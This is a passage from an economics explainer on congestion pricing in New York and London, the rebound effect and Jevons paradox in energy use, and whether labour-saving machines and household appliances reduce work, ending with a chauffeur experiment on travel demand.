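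Garcia-López and colleagues knew which stretches had tolls in 2005, but not how much drivers paid. Most of these tolls were meant to fund the roads rather than reduce congestion, and the result holds without the 14 cities that had adopted congestion pricing by 2020. The result is therefore evidence about ordinary motorway tolls, and only indirectly about congestion charges.

The estimate is also imprecise. The instrument, based on the length of Roman roads, is weak in this comparison, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between untolled and fully tolled cities runs from almost zero to about 3.1.

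A flat toll should weaken the response to new lanes, because crowding then affects a smaller part of a trip's cost. But in the simple model, with b and e at 2, even a toll as large as all the other costs of the trip would lower the elasticity only from 0.80 to 0.67. A toll that cleared most of the congestion could lower it further. Still, motorway tolls are common in some countries and rare in others, so national differences may account for part of the gap, and the size of the result is less certain than its direction.

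### New York since January 2025

New York provides a more direct test. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends. The charge falls to $2.25 at night, and the highways along the two rivers are exempt. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50.

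The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs both the charge and much of the city's public transport. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone between January and October 2025 than would have without the charge. The agency based this comparison on counts of about 640,000 vehicles a day in October 2022 and 2023, which it adjusted for the seasons. The reduction was 8 per cent in January and reached 14 per cent in June and August. Driving inside the zone fell by less, about 7 per cent.

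Some drivers changed only their time of travel. Weekday entries rose between 4 and 5 a.m., just before the full charge begins, and fell most in the two hours after 5.

Entries have not risen since. Weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of the agency's records. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 per cent, while those by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2 per cent.

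The speed figures seem to contradict one another. The MTA reports that traffic in the zone and on the exempt highways was 4.6 per cent faster in the first ten months of 2025 than a year before. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, an article by a supporter of the charge, finds from taxi and Uber records that speeds at the end of the year were barely higher than a year earlier. The city's measure, based on yellow taxis, has since dropped to 6.5 miles an hour, which SparkyData describes as the lowest in its open records.

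*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the charge made traffic in the zone 11 per cent faster than it would have been without it. The estimate uses Google Maps data to build a comparison from other large American cities.

Accounting for the earlier trend resolves much of the disagreement. Vital City calculates that speeds in the zone fell by about 5 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If they would have fallen by another 5 per cent in 2025 without the charge, an actual rise of 4.6 per cent means the charge made traffic about 10 per cent faster, and level speeds mean it made traffic about 5 per cent faster. In either case, a driver who compares 2025 with 2024 will see much less improvement than the charge produced.

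Cook and colleagues estimate that the gain in speed in New York fell from 15 per cent in the first four months to 10 per cent afterwards. They think drivers returned as they learned that the streets were faster, which is also how a widened road refills. On a free road, drivers can keep coming until little of the saving is left, but in New York each returning driver still has to pay $9, so drivers stop returning while the streets are still faster than they would have been without the charge.

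The charge is a poor match for Pigou's tax in other ways. Vital City estimates that each minute of driving in the zone delays other vehicles by a total of two minutes, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a congested road, and that the toll covers a small fraction of this harm. A delivery van that circulates all day pays once. Taxis and ride-hailing cars, whose passengers pay little, made up about 34 per cent of weekday entries in 2025, up from an estimated 27.5 per cent in 2023. The article proposes charging them by the minute instead.

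An average also hides large differences between streets. Eno Center for Transportation's *Has New York’s Congestion Pricing Reduced Congestion?* reports that traffic on part of Eighth Avenue sped up from 7.6 to 15.5 miles an hour, while traffic on 42nd Street near Grand Central slowed from 3.9 to 1.7.

### The roads outside the zone

Before the charge launched, 90 per cent of economists in one survey expected it to reduce congestion substantially inside the zone, but most were unsure whether traffic would increase just outside. Drivers might go round the zone, or they might give up the whole trip, which would free space on roads outside the zone as well as inside it.

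The second effect seems to have been stronger. Cook and colleagues sorted roads by the share of their drivers who had also been using streets in the zone. Where that share was above 80 per cent, as in the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, speeds rose by an average of 6.4 per cent. On highways and main roads where the share was below 20 per cent, speeds still rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent.

These small gains add up because so many trips never enter the zone. An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week in total, not counting anything the toll revenue buys. New York's drivers come out ahead as a group even before the city spends that revenue, unlike those in the two-road example, mainly because so many people who pay no toll travel slightly faster.

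### Why London's delays came back

London has charged drivers to enter its centre since February 2003. *Everyone hates congestion pricing…until it is shown to save time*, a post from the American free-market think tank CEI, reports that traffic fell by 27 per cent as a result. Transport for London measured an initial fall of about 30 per cent in delays, but by 2007 delays were back to their 2002 level.

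Returning drivers can't be the main reason, because far fewer vehicles were entering the zone than before the charge. Transport for London blamed extensive roadworks, many of them to replace old water mains, and changes that gave buses, cyclists and pedestrians more street space and more time at traffic lights. Minicabs, which were exempt from the charge until 2019, multiplied in the following decade.

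On this account, London charged for its roads and reduced their capacity at the same time, and the two effects on speed roughly cancelled out. Some of the reduction was deliberate and benefited bus passengers and pedestrians. Similarly, SparkyData notes that the number of vehicles entering Manhattan's centre has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet yellow taxis became slower during the 2010s. A charge can limit the number of vehicles entering without making streets faster if the city uses the space for something else. London's charge may still have been working when delays returned, since streets with less room and no charge would probably have been even slower.

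### Toll lanes and carpool lanes

American states often charge for one or two new lanes and leave the rest of the highway free. The toll limits traffic only in the lanes that have it. Drivers who move into those lanes leave room in the free lanes, and other drivers take that room. The new lanes therefore induce traffic, though supporters sometimes argue that they don't because the price keeps them from filling up.

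Suppose four crowded free lanes carry 8,000 cars an hour, and a new toll lane attracts 1,600 of them. With b and e at 2, newcomers fill most of the space those cars leave, and traffic in the free lanes settles at about 7,650 cars an hour. The highway now carries about 9,250 in total. A fifth free lane would have brought the total to about 9,560, so the toll makes little difference to the amount of traffic. Some of the newcomers will have come from other roads or hours, as they would with a free lane.

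Anthony Downs points out in Access Magazine that toll lanes work only if the lanes beside them stay congested, because nobody would pay if the free lanes were fast. He still favours toll lanes because anyone in a hurry on a given day can buy a quick trip, and people with little money can keep using the free lanes.

A new carpool lane has the same weakness. When carpoolers move into it, solo drivers fill the space they leave in the ordinary lanes. This may help explain why the ordinary lanes of Interstate 405 gained so little speed. Converting an existing lane to carpool use would add no capacity, but Downs advises against it because it leaves less room for everyone else.

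### Who pays, and who objects

The most common objection is that a charge favours the rich. A queue delays everyone, whereas a $9 charge matters much more to a cleaner than to a banker. Downs expected many Americans to reject peak-hour tolls for this reason.

Part of the reply is that traffic also sped up in poorer areas. According to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025), the New York researchers found that, if anything, speeds rose most in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, where the median household income averages about $44,500. This doesn't show who pays the toll or who has stopped driving. Someone on a low wage who must drive into Manhattan at eight in the morning may well be worse off, because the minutes saved are worth less to them than the $9 toll.

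Whether poorer people gain overall therefore depends heavily on how the city uses the money. New York's charge raised more than $550 million after costs in its first year, according to the MTA press release *ICYMI* (2026), and by law that money must go to public transport. Garcia-López and colleagues recommend that Europe also use the revenue for public transport, partly because they think charges may otherwise burden poorer people most.

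Downs also expected drivers to see a charge as "just another tax" on top of the petrol tax. But unlike such a charge, a petrol tax gives drivers little reason to avoid the times and places where they delay other people most, because it costs about the same per mile on an empty road at night as in the rush hour.

Another fear was that traffic avoiding Manhattan would pollute poorer districts such as those along the Cross Bronx Expressway. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that the city's health department found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone. It also found that the charge had made no difference to air quality across the city. This weakens a Cornell University finding, publicised by the MTA, that fine-particle pollution inside the zone fell by 22 per cent. Cook and colleagues found no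 measurable change in fine particles either.

They also found no measurable effect on spending in shops and restaurants. Kessler (2026) recalls in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* that Donald Trump had predicted "businesses will flee".

Political resistance delayed the charge for decades. Vickrey first proposed one for Manhattan in the 1950s. Congress blocked a later plan in 1977, the city's next attempt ended in 1987, and another failed in the state legislature in 2008. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the current scheme weeks before it was due to start in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9 instead of $15.

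Public opinion of the charge improved after it began. Cook and colleagues cite research that suggests this happens because people struggle to imagine how traffic will settle once everyone has adjusted. Before a charge starts, people can easily picture paying it, but they may not expect traffic to move faster.

The federal government has tried to end the New York charge. A court order in May 2025 kept it in effect while the case continued, and Streetsblog USA's *Congestion Pricing Archives* lists another federal attempt since then. If the charge stays in place, it will rise to $12 in 2028.

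## Does more efficient use of energy lead to more energy use?

Most drivers use roads for free but pay for every litre of fuel. Fuel use can still grow when engines become more efficient, because each litre goes further and driving becomes cheaper. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect for coal in *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last.

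### Jevons on steam engines and iron

Many of Jevons's contemporaries expected better engines and furnaces to make up for scarcer coal. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that using coal more economically raises the total amount burned. Suppose a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron. Profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and people buy more of it. Eventually, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Jevons thought the same general rule applied to labour-saving machines and lower tolls.

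Jevons's main evidence was the history of the steam engine. In 1769 the average engine could raise about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot with a bushel of coal. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the best engine could raise 80 million. The earliest engines had burned so much coal for the work they did that hardly anyone used them, and each improvement made new jobs worthwhile, such as draining deeper mines. Jevons expected the next improvement to do the same for the steam plough, which could barely compete with horses.

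In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, while the iron industry's total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

Jevons could not say how much of that growth came from efficiency. Britain was building railways, and its population and trade were growing. A writer he quotes says the new smelting process caused the rapid growth of the iron trade only "in some part". Coal had also become cheaper to deliver. One canal had halved the price of coal in Manchester, which would have encouraged people to burn more even if no engine had improved. To isolate the effect of efficiency, Jevons would have needed to know how much coal Britain would have burned with its old engines and furnaces.

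He also excluded household fires from his argument, although they used about a third of the coal. He thought most of the coal saved at home would be left for later generations.

### When does total use rise?

Let *a* be the amount of service, such as distance or light, that a unit of energy provides, compared with the amount before an improvement. If the price of energy stays the same, the cost of the service varies as 1/a. As in the model of road traffic, *e* is the percentage by which use grows when its cost falls by one per cent. Then:

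use of the service varies as a^e

energy use varies as a^e ÷ a = a^(e − 1)

Energy use therefore falls if e is less than one and rises if e is greater than one. The *rebound effect* is the share of the expected saving that people lose by using more:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The *Jevons paradox*, which economists also call "backfire", is a rebound of more than 100 per cent.

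Suppose someone drives 10,000 kilometres a year and uses 800 litres of petrol. With a new engine, the car goes 25 per cent further on each litre, so the same driving would need 640 litres, or 20 per cent less.

| Response of driving to fuel cost (e) | Distance driven | Petrol used | Change in petrol | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 km | 640 litres | −20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10,460 km | 669 litres | −16% | 18% |
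| 0.5 | 11,180 km | 716 litres | −11% | 47% |
| 1 | 12,500 km | 800 litres | 0% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 13,370 km | 855 litres | +7% | 135% |

For small improvements, the rebound is roughly equal to e.

The same formula gives a rough check on the Scottish iron figures. If tripled efficiency alone had caused the tenfold rise in coal use, e would have to be about 3.1. Coal was only part of the cost of iron, so buyers would have had to respond even more strongly to the price of iron. General growth probably accounts for much of the rise in coal use.

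### From one car to a whole economy

The extra driving in the table is a *direct rebound*, more use of the service that has become cheaper. An *indirect rebound* comes from other purchases, as when a driver uses the savings on petrol to buy a flight. The *economy-wide rebound* is the total effect, including changes in prices, wages and investment.

Energy prices can change because a saving in one place makes fuel cheaper everywhere. If American cars need less petrol, the world price of oil falls and people elsewhere burn more. For a small saving, the share lost in this way is:

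demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Both elasticities are with respect to the price of oil, ignoring minus signs. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the share is 29 per cent. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, suspect that the figure for oil is between 20 and 30 per cent. The share is always below 100 per cent, so cheaper oil can't produce the Jevons paradox by itself. Most claims of backfire rely on efficiency speeding up economic growth, which is much harder to measure.

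### Cars and household appliances

For driving and household electricity, the direct rebound is usually modest. Gillingham and colleagues selected the studies they considered most reliable, nearly all from North America, and most of these imply a rebound of 5 to 25 per cent in the short or medium run. It is 12 per cent for household electricity in Connecticut and 23 per cent for new cars in California. A German estimate for driving is higher, at 46 per cent.

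Most such studies measure how people respond to fuel prices and assume they respond the same way to efficiency. That may be wrong, because drivers see the price of petrol whenever they fill up but may rarely think about their car's efficiency. Studies that compare the two responses disagree about which is larger.

The rebound seems to grow with time. Qiu and He (2016), in *Are Chinese transport policies effective?*, cite an American estimate for driving of 4.5 per cent in the short run and 22.2 per cent in the long run. There is only weak evidence that the rebound is larger in poorer countries, though one might expect it to be, because more people there want energy services they can't yet afford. Qiu and He cite one estimate of 96 per cent for passenger transport in urban China and another of about 26 per cent for road passenger transport across the country.

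Results for appliances are harder to interpret because new machines often differ from old ones in more than efficiency. In a field experiment that Gillingham and colleagues describe, households that received more efficient washing machines washed slightly more clothes, which implied an elasticity of only 0.06. But the new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes. When Mexico subsidised new appliances, electricity use fell by just 7 per cent in households that replaced a refrigerator and rose in those that replaced an air conditioner. The new refrigerators may have been bigger and the air conditioners quieter. These figures measure the effect of a whole programme, including the subsidy, so they are weak evidence about the effect of efficiency alone.

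A more efficient machine may cost more, which leaves its owner with less to spend on other things. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore defines the rebound by comparing a household's use of energy services after it invests in efficiency with what it would have used without the investment. Defined this way, the rebound changes over time as the household's wealth changes.

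Estimates of the rebound effect are much higher when they include what people do with the money they save. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, reports British estimates of 41 per cent for household gas, 48 per cent for electricity and 78 per cent for vehicle fuel, so some saving remains in each case. The researchers calculated these from the greenhouse gas emissions caused by everything households buy.

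### Three centuries of lighting

Artificial light is the best-known case of a very large rebound. According to Stern, Tsao and colleagues found that spending on lighting stayed at a constant share of national income for three centuries, even as lamps became far more efficient. People must have bought far more light as it became cheaper.

Whether this amounts to a 100 per cent rebound depends on how much of the growth came from higher incomes. Suppose incomes rise tenfold, light becomes a hundred times cheaper, and people still spend the same share of their income on light. They then use a thousand times as much of it. If demand for light rises in proportion to income, higher incomes account for a tenfold increase and cheaper light for the remaining hundredfold, so e is 1 and the rebound is 100 per cent. But if each one per cent of extra income raises demand for light by 1.5 per cent, higher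 incomes account for a 32-fold increase and cheaper light for another 32-fold, so e is only 0.75.

The calculation also assumes that light became cheaper only because lamps improved. Cheaper fuel would have increased the use of light too, just as the canal helped to increase the use of coal in Manchester. Today's households may respond less to better bulbs, since someone whose rooms are already bright has little reason to use more light.

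### The dispute over whole economies

Researchers have argued about economy-wide backfire since around 1980. In 2009 Steve Sorrell, a British energy researcher, found only "suggestive or indirect" evidence for it, though he thought economy-wide rebounds were probably larger than people usually assumed. In 2013 Gillingham and other researchers wrote in *Nature* that talk of backfire was a distraction and that the economy-wide rebound was at most 60 per cent. In a later review, Gillingham and colleagues again found little support for backfire, but acknowledged that the effect on growth, on which Jevons's argument depended heavily, was the least understood part of the subject.

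Theory allows either result. In a simple model that Stern describes, the short-run rebound across an economy is:

σ ÷ (1 − energy's share of costs)

Here σ measures how easily firms can substitute energy for labour and machines. Some research puts σ between 0.6 and 1. If energy makes up a tenth of costs, the rebound is between 67 and 111 per cent, so we can't tell from the model whether efficiency saves energy.

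More detailed models also give conflicting results. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies, 21 of which simulated a whole economy. They concluded that the rebound may use up more than half of the expected savings. In two of the simulations, where industry became 5 per cent more efficient, the rebound was about 30 per cent for the United Kingdom and over 130 per cent for Scotland, largely because Scotland exports much more of its electricity. Some of those exports may have replaced electricity that England would have generated, so a rebound above 100 per cent in Scotland need not mean that Britain as a whole uses more energy.

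Nearly all the simulations assume that efficiency improvements cost nothing and save only energy. Many new machines also save labour and materials, and Brockway and colleagues point out that such machines could lead to larger rebounds by increasing output further.

The estimates closest to 100 per cent mostly come from statistical studies of past energy use. *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern, 2021) found a rebound of about 100 per cent in the United States after four years. *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?* (Berner, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) found 78 to 101 per cent after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. The most recent study, *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025), used American data from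 1976 to 2024. In most periods, the rebound came close to 100 per cent within about three years. It clearly exceeded 100 per cent only for improvements around 1990, at the start of a decade of falling energy prices.

These studies all infer improvements in efficiency rather than observing them directly. Researchers look for a fall in energy use that their model can't explain by changes in energy prices or economic output, and treat it as the result of better efficiency. Then they measure how much of the fall remains a few years later. If energy use drops by 2 per cent and is still 0.2 per cent lower three years afterwards, they record a rebound of 90 per cent.

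The weakness of this method is that energy use can drop and recover for other reasons. An unusually mild winter would lower it, for example, and the model could count the return of normal weather as a rebound. Berner and colleagues add between 41 and 56 other economic series for each country, on subjects such as employment, prices and trade, but these would not necessarily capture the weather. Santetti also removes the long-run trend from energy use before estimating the rebound. A permanent saving would be part of that trend, so the method makes savings look more temporary than they are.

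Stern, who worked on two of these studies, accepts that it is easy to question whether the method identifies efficiency improvements at all. He finds some support in economic history for a large rebound. Developing countries use about as much energy per unit of output as today's rich countries did at the same income, even though they can buy much more efficient products. But richer people may choose goods that require more energy. One model that tries to separate the two explanations gives a rebound of 50 per cent.

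The evidence as a whole supports an economy-wide rebound of more than 50 per cent better than it supports one of 100 per cent. *The rebound effect* (Stern, 2025), an encyclopaedia entry, describes backfire as still debated.

A tax can prevent much of the rebound, as a toll can keep traffic moving quickly on a widened road. In the petrol example, a tax that raised the price of fuel by 25 per cent would leave the fuel cost of each kilometre unchanged. The driver would have no new reason to drive further, so petrol use would fall by the full 20 per cent. Santetti cites a model of Austrian households in which a 43 per cent tax on fossil fuels cancels the entire rebound.

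### Is induced traffic a special case of the Jevons paradox?

Induced traffic and the Jevons paradox both occur because people use more of something when it takes less money or time. The Jevons paradox starts with more efficient use of a resource, whereas widening a road adds more of the resource without reducing how much each car needs. Widening a road is closer to opening a new coal mine, which would unsurprisingly lead a country to burn more coal. Popular accounts often leave out this difference and call induced traffic "a special case" of the Jevons paradox, with road capacity as the resource.

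The comparison works better if the resource is drivers' time. A wider road reduces the minutes each trip takes, just as a better furnace reduces the coal needed for each ton of iron. If all costs are in minutes and trips vary as cost^(−e), the total time people spend driving varies as:

cost × cost^(−e) = cost^(1 − e)

When trips take less time, total driving time rises only if e is greater than one, which is also the condition for the Jevons paradox. In the earlier example of 100 trips on a road that gained 10 per cent in capacity, e was 2 and total driving time rose from 3,000 minutes to about 3,117. If e were 0.5, traffic would still grow by 4.9 per cent, but total driving time would fall to about 2,860 minutes. Induced traffic is therefore always a kind of rebound, but it is an example of the Jevons paradox only when e is greater than one.

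Another difference is that drivers slow one another down, while switching on a lamp does not dim anyone else's. If e is 2, people whose lamps become 25 per cent more efficient will use 56 per cent more light, while 25 per cent more capacity on a busy road brings only about 20 per cent more traffic. Energy users can raise the price of fuel for one another, but the extra money goes to producers, whereas time spent in a queue is lost.

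People can therefore benefit from greater efficiency even when the rebound is complete. If lamps become 25 per cent more efficient and the rebound is 100 per cent, people get 25 per cent more light for the same money, whereas drivers gain nothing from a wider road if traffic grows in step with its capacity. In a blog post with the same title as his review, *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (2020), Stern says that efficiency is still worth having in this case, although it probably does little for the environment. Gillingham and colleagues add that the extra use makes society worse off only if the pollution and other harm it causes outweigh what consumers gain.

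Both effects apply when an efficient car uses a crowded road. Suppose a trip costs £8, of which £2 is fuel and the rest is time. A car that goes 25 per cent further on each litre cuts the fuel cost to £1.60 and the total to £7.60. With e at 2, driving would grow by about 11 per cent on roads that never got crowded, and the rebound in fuel would be 43 per cent. On a busy road where each 1 per cent of extra traffic adds about 2 per cent to the trip time, driving would grow by only about 2.5 per cent and the rebound would be about 10 per cent.

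## Do labour-saving machines reduce the amount of work?

Jevons thought that labour-saving machines increase the demand for labour, just as efficient furnaces increase the demand for coal. A loom that halves the labour in a yard of cloth makes the cloth cheaper, and if people then buy more than twice as much, the mills need more workers than before. Employment in American textile mills grew in this way for decades before it shrank. Housework and private driving are harder to judge, because people mostly do both for themselves in their own unpaid time.

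### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows that employment in a single industry follows the same formula as energy use if wages are the only cost and firms compete. Employment varies as A^(e − 1), where *A* is here output per hour and *e* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Higher productivity therefore adds jobs if *e* is greater than one and removes them if *e* is less than one. The case in which it adds jobs corresponds to a rebound of more than 100 per cent, where using coal more efficiently increases the total amount burned.

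In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making it took more than three times as much labour. Population growth accounts for some of the increase. Between 1958 and 2011, however, the number of American production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in woven cloth and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Imports explain part of the loss, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

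Bessen attributes this to a fall in e. The table gives rough estimates of e at the beginning and end of each industry's record, and what the formula implies for jobs if output per hour rises by 10 per cent.

| Industry | Year | Elasticity of demand to price (e) | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | +11% |
| Cotton cloth | 1995 | 0.02 | −9% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +27% |
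| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −8% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +73% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −8% |

To explain the fall, Bessen draws on the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. Suppose a town has uses for 10,000 yards of cloth, with values ranging evenly from nothing to £10 a yard, and weavers earn £8 an hour.

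| Yards made per hour | Price per yard | Yards sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.6 | £5 | 5,000 | 3,125 |
| 4 | £2 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 | £1 | 9,000 | 1,125 |

Better looms create work until the price falls to £5, where e is exactly one. After that the town has most of the cloth it wants, and each improvement reduces the number of jobs. Bessen proves that employment also rises and then falls under several other common distributions of the values.

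The model fits the history closely, but many smooth curves would fit a series that climbs for a century and then levels off, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate for cars in 1910 is especially hard to take literally, since cars were improving as well as getting cheaper. Rising incomes could also have caused the early growth. Bessen replies that American income per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold, so prices changed far more than incomes. The growth also followed particular inventions: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913.

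The formula covers one industry, and people who lose jobs there may find work in another. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but could still force many workers into disruptive moves to new industries.

It also assumes that people still do part of the work. If a machine does all of it, extra sales create no jobs in that occupation, however large e is. Full automation of an occupation has been rare. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

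### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Cash machines are a popular example of automation that did not eliminate the jobs it threatened. Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, argues that such technology moves workers into new jobs instead of replacing them entirely. According to Bessen's figures, repeated in Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs*, the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

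Those two figures imply that urban branches had about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total. Nationally, the number of tellers held steady or rose slightly as the machines spread, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Fortune (2026) calls the number broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. But the American population grew by more than a third in those thirty years, so there were fewer tellers for each customer.

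Cash machines may not fully explain the new branches either. An article quoted on Hacker News, a discussion forum, points out that deregulation was also allowing banks to open more branches. Without deregulation, the machines might have eliminated many jobs.

Teller jobs did eventually decline. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts just over 340,000, nearly 30 per cent fewer than in 2010, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to fall another 13 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Fortune attributes the decline to mobile banking. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, reports that customers who bank by phone rely less on branch visits, which contributes to closures. Adams and Sherlund's *Where's the Branch?* reports that the number of American branches fell 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024.

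This decline differs from the one in Bessen's mills, where people had nearly all the cloth they wanted. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but phones gave customers a substitute for branches. Bessen's model assumes that no close substitute is getting much cheaper, so nobody could have used even an accurate elasticity from the 1990s to predict the effect of phones.

### Housework before and after 1965

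In the 1920s, researchers working with the US Department of Agriculture persuaded more than 2,000 homemakers to record how they spent a week. The homemakers averaged slightly over 51 hours of housework, according to the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*. The sociologist Joann Vanek compared diaries from this period with a national survey from 1965. By then most homes had electricity, running water and a range of appliances. Yet Vanek concluded in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had half a century earlier.

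The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines did not reduce housework, partly because standards rose. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* makes the same case appliance by appliance. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year began to vacuum them every week, and teenagers began to change their underwear every day. By the 1980s, the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964.

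The other part of the explanation is that households lost help. The United States had about 91 household servants for every thousand households in 1910 and 58 in 1920. Many families, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing out, and the electric washer brought that work home. Once housewives could drive, they took on more of the travel too, as grocers stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls.

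Only the higher standards resemble induced demand. Clean shirts took less time and effort, so families used more of them. When a housewife takes over a laundress's washing, the work has only moved, as traffic does when drivers switch to a widened road from the street beside it. Her diary shows more hours of work, but the household as a whole may be doing less than before.

*Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) allows a rough estimate of how much work moved from servants. Servants worked about eight hours a week for the average American household in 1900 and about one in 1950. This drop of about seven hours is slightly larger than the fall in women's own housework, which averaged 47 hours a week in 1900 and 41 in 1965 for women aged 18 to 64, including shopping and childcare.

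Economists had often quoted a fall of about 42 hours a week in the time housewives spent on housework between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced that estimate to a table that added the hours of servants and relatives to the housewife's, and to the assumptions of an activist who had done no survey. In Ramey's corrected series, the fall for housewives is about six hours a week, and smaller families and better education can account for all of it. In data from the 1920s, women with electricity and plumbing did about as much housework as women without them.

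But after 1965, women's average housework fell by nine hours a week in ten years, and by 2005 it was down to 29 hours. More women had paid jobs, which left less time for housework, but married women without jobs also cut theirs by about eight hours a week between 1965 and 1975. Most of their saving was in laundry, clothing care, cooking and washing up. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved the time that the vacuum cleaner had not, and also mentions birth control and the women's movement. Families may also have had nearly all the clean laundry they wanted by then, much as Bessen's customers had enough cloth.

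Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the original farm diaries, many of which were found in the US National Archives, and say they refute Vanek. Their comparison covers 85 years, including the decades when Ramey finds the steepest fall. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the years before 1965 than that claim implies. The Society Pages reports that women's housework fell steeply between 1965 and 2012, with much less change after 1985.

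Men took up much of the housework that women gave up. Men aged 18 to 64 did about 13 hours a week more in 2005 than in 1900, and Ramey finds that the average for all adults of that age hardly changed. Across the whole population, including children and the elderly, the average rose from 16.4 hours a week to 18.5. A century of appliances therefore did little to reduce the total time people spent on housework, but they had cleaner homes and better meals, and the work was much less exhausting.

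### Parkinson's law

Housework might also have taken as long as before because housewives had the time. The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available. In his example, an elderly woman with nothing else to do takes a whole day to send a postcard to her niece. Parkinson was mainly interested in officials, whose number at the British Admiralty rose by 78 per cent between 1914 and 1928, although the navy lost two thirds of its largest warships.

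Mogridge's sentence about traffic expanding to meet the available road space resembles Parkinson's law, but the mechanism is different. People drive more on a wider road because each trip is quicker, and they benefit from the extra driving. In Parkinson's example, the postcard has not become any easier to write, and the woman still sends only one. Parkinson's law therefore predicts that the same result will take more hours, whereas induced demand predicts an increase in the result itself.

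By that test, the tenfold increase in laundry looks like induced demand, at least where the housewife was not simply replacing a laundress. Parkinson's law may still explain some of the hours spent on housework. *Less Work For Mother?* reports that housewives with full-time jobs managed with about 35 hours a week, while those without jobs took 50 to 60. The employed women may have worked faster, accepted lower standards or bought more help, and the hours alone can't show which.

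### A week with a chauffeur

A self-driving car would remove most of the work of driving without making the trip shorter. People could read or sleep, so an hour in the car would be less of a burden, and they could send the car out by itself. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) tested how much more people would travel with such a car by giving 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Nine households had the chauffeur for two weeks and the rest for one.

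The chauffeur drove the household's own car and could run errands alone. The household still paid for fuel, parking and tolls, so the chauffeur mainly saved it the work of driving. The researchers compared the weeks with a chauffeur to ordinary weeks before and after.

| Measure | Change with a chauffeur |
|---|---|
| Vehicle-kilometres travelled (VKT) | +60% |
| VKT, leaving out trips with only the chauffeur in the car | +33% |
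| Trips by all modes | +25% |
| Trips by all modes, leaving out those with only the chauffeur | +3% |
| Public transport trips | −71% |
| Ride-hailing trips | −58% |
| Bicycle trips | −37% |

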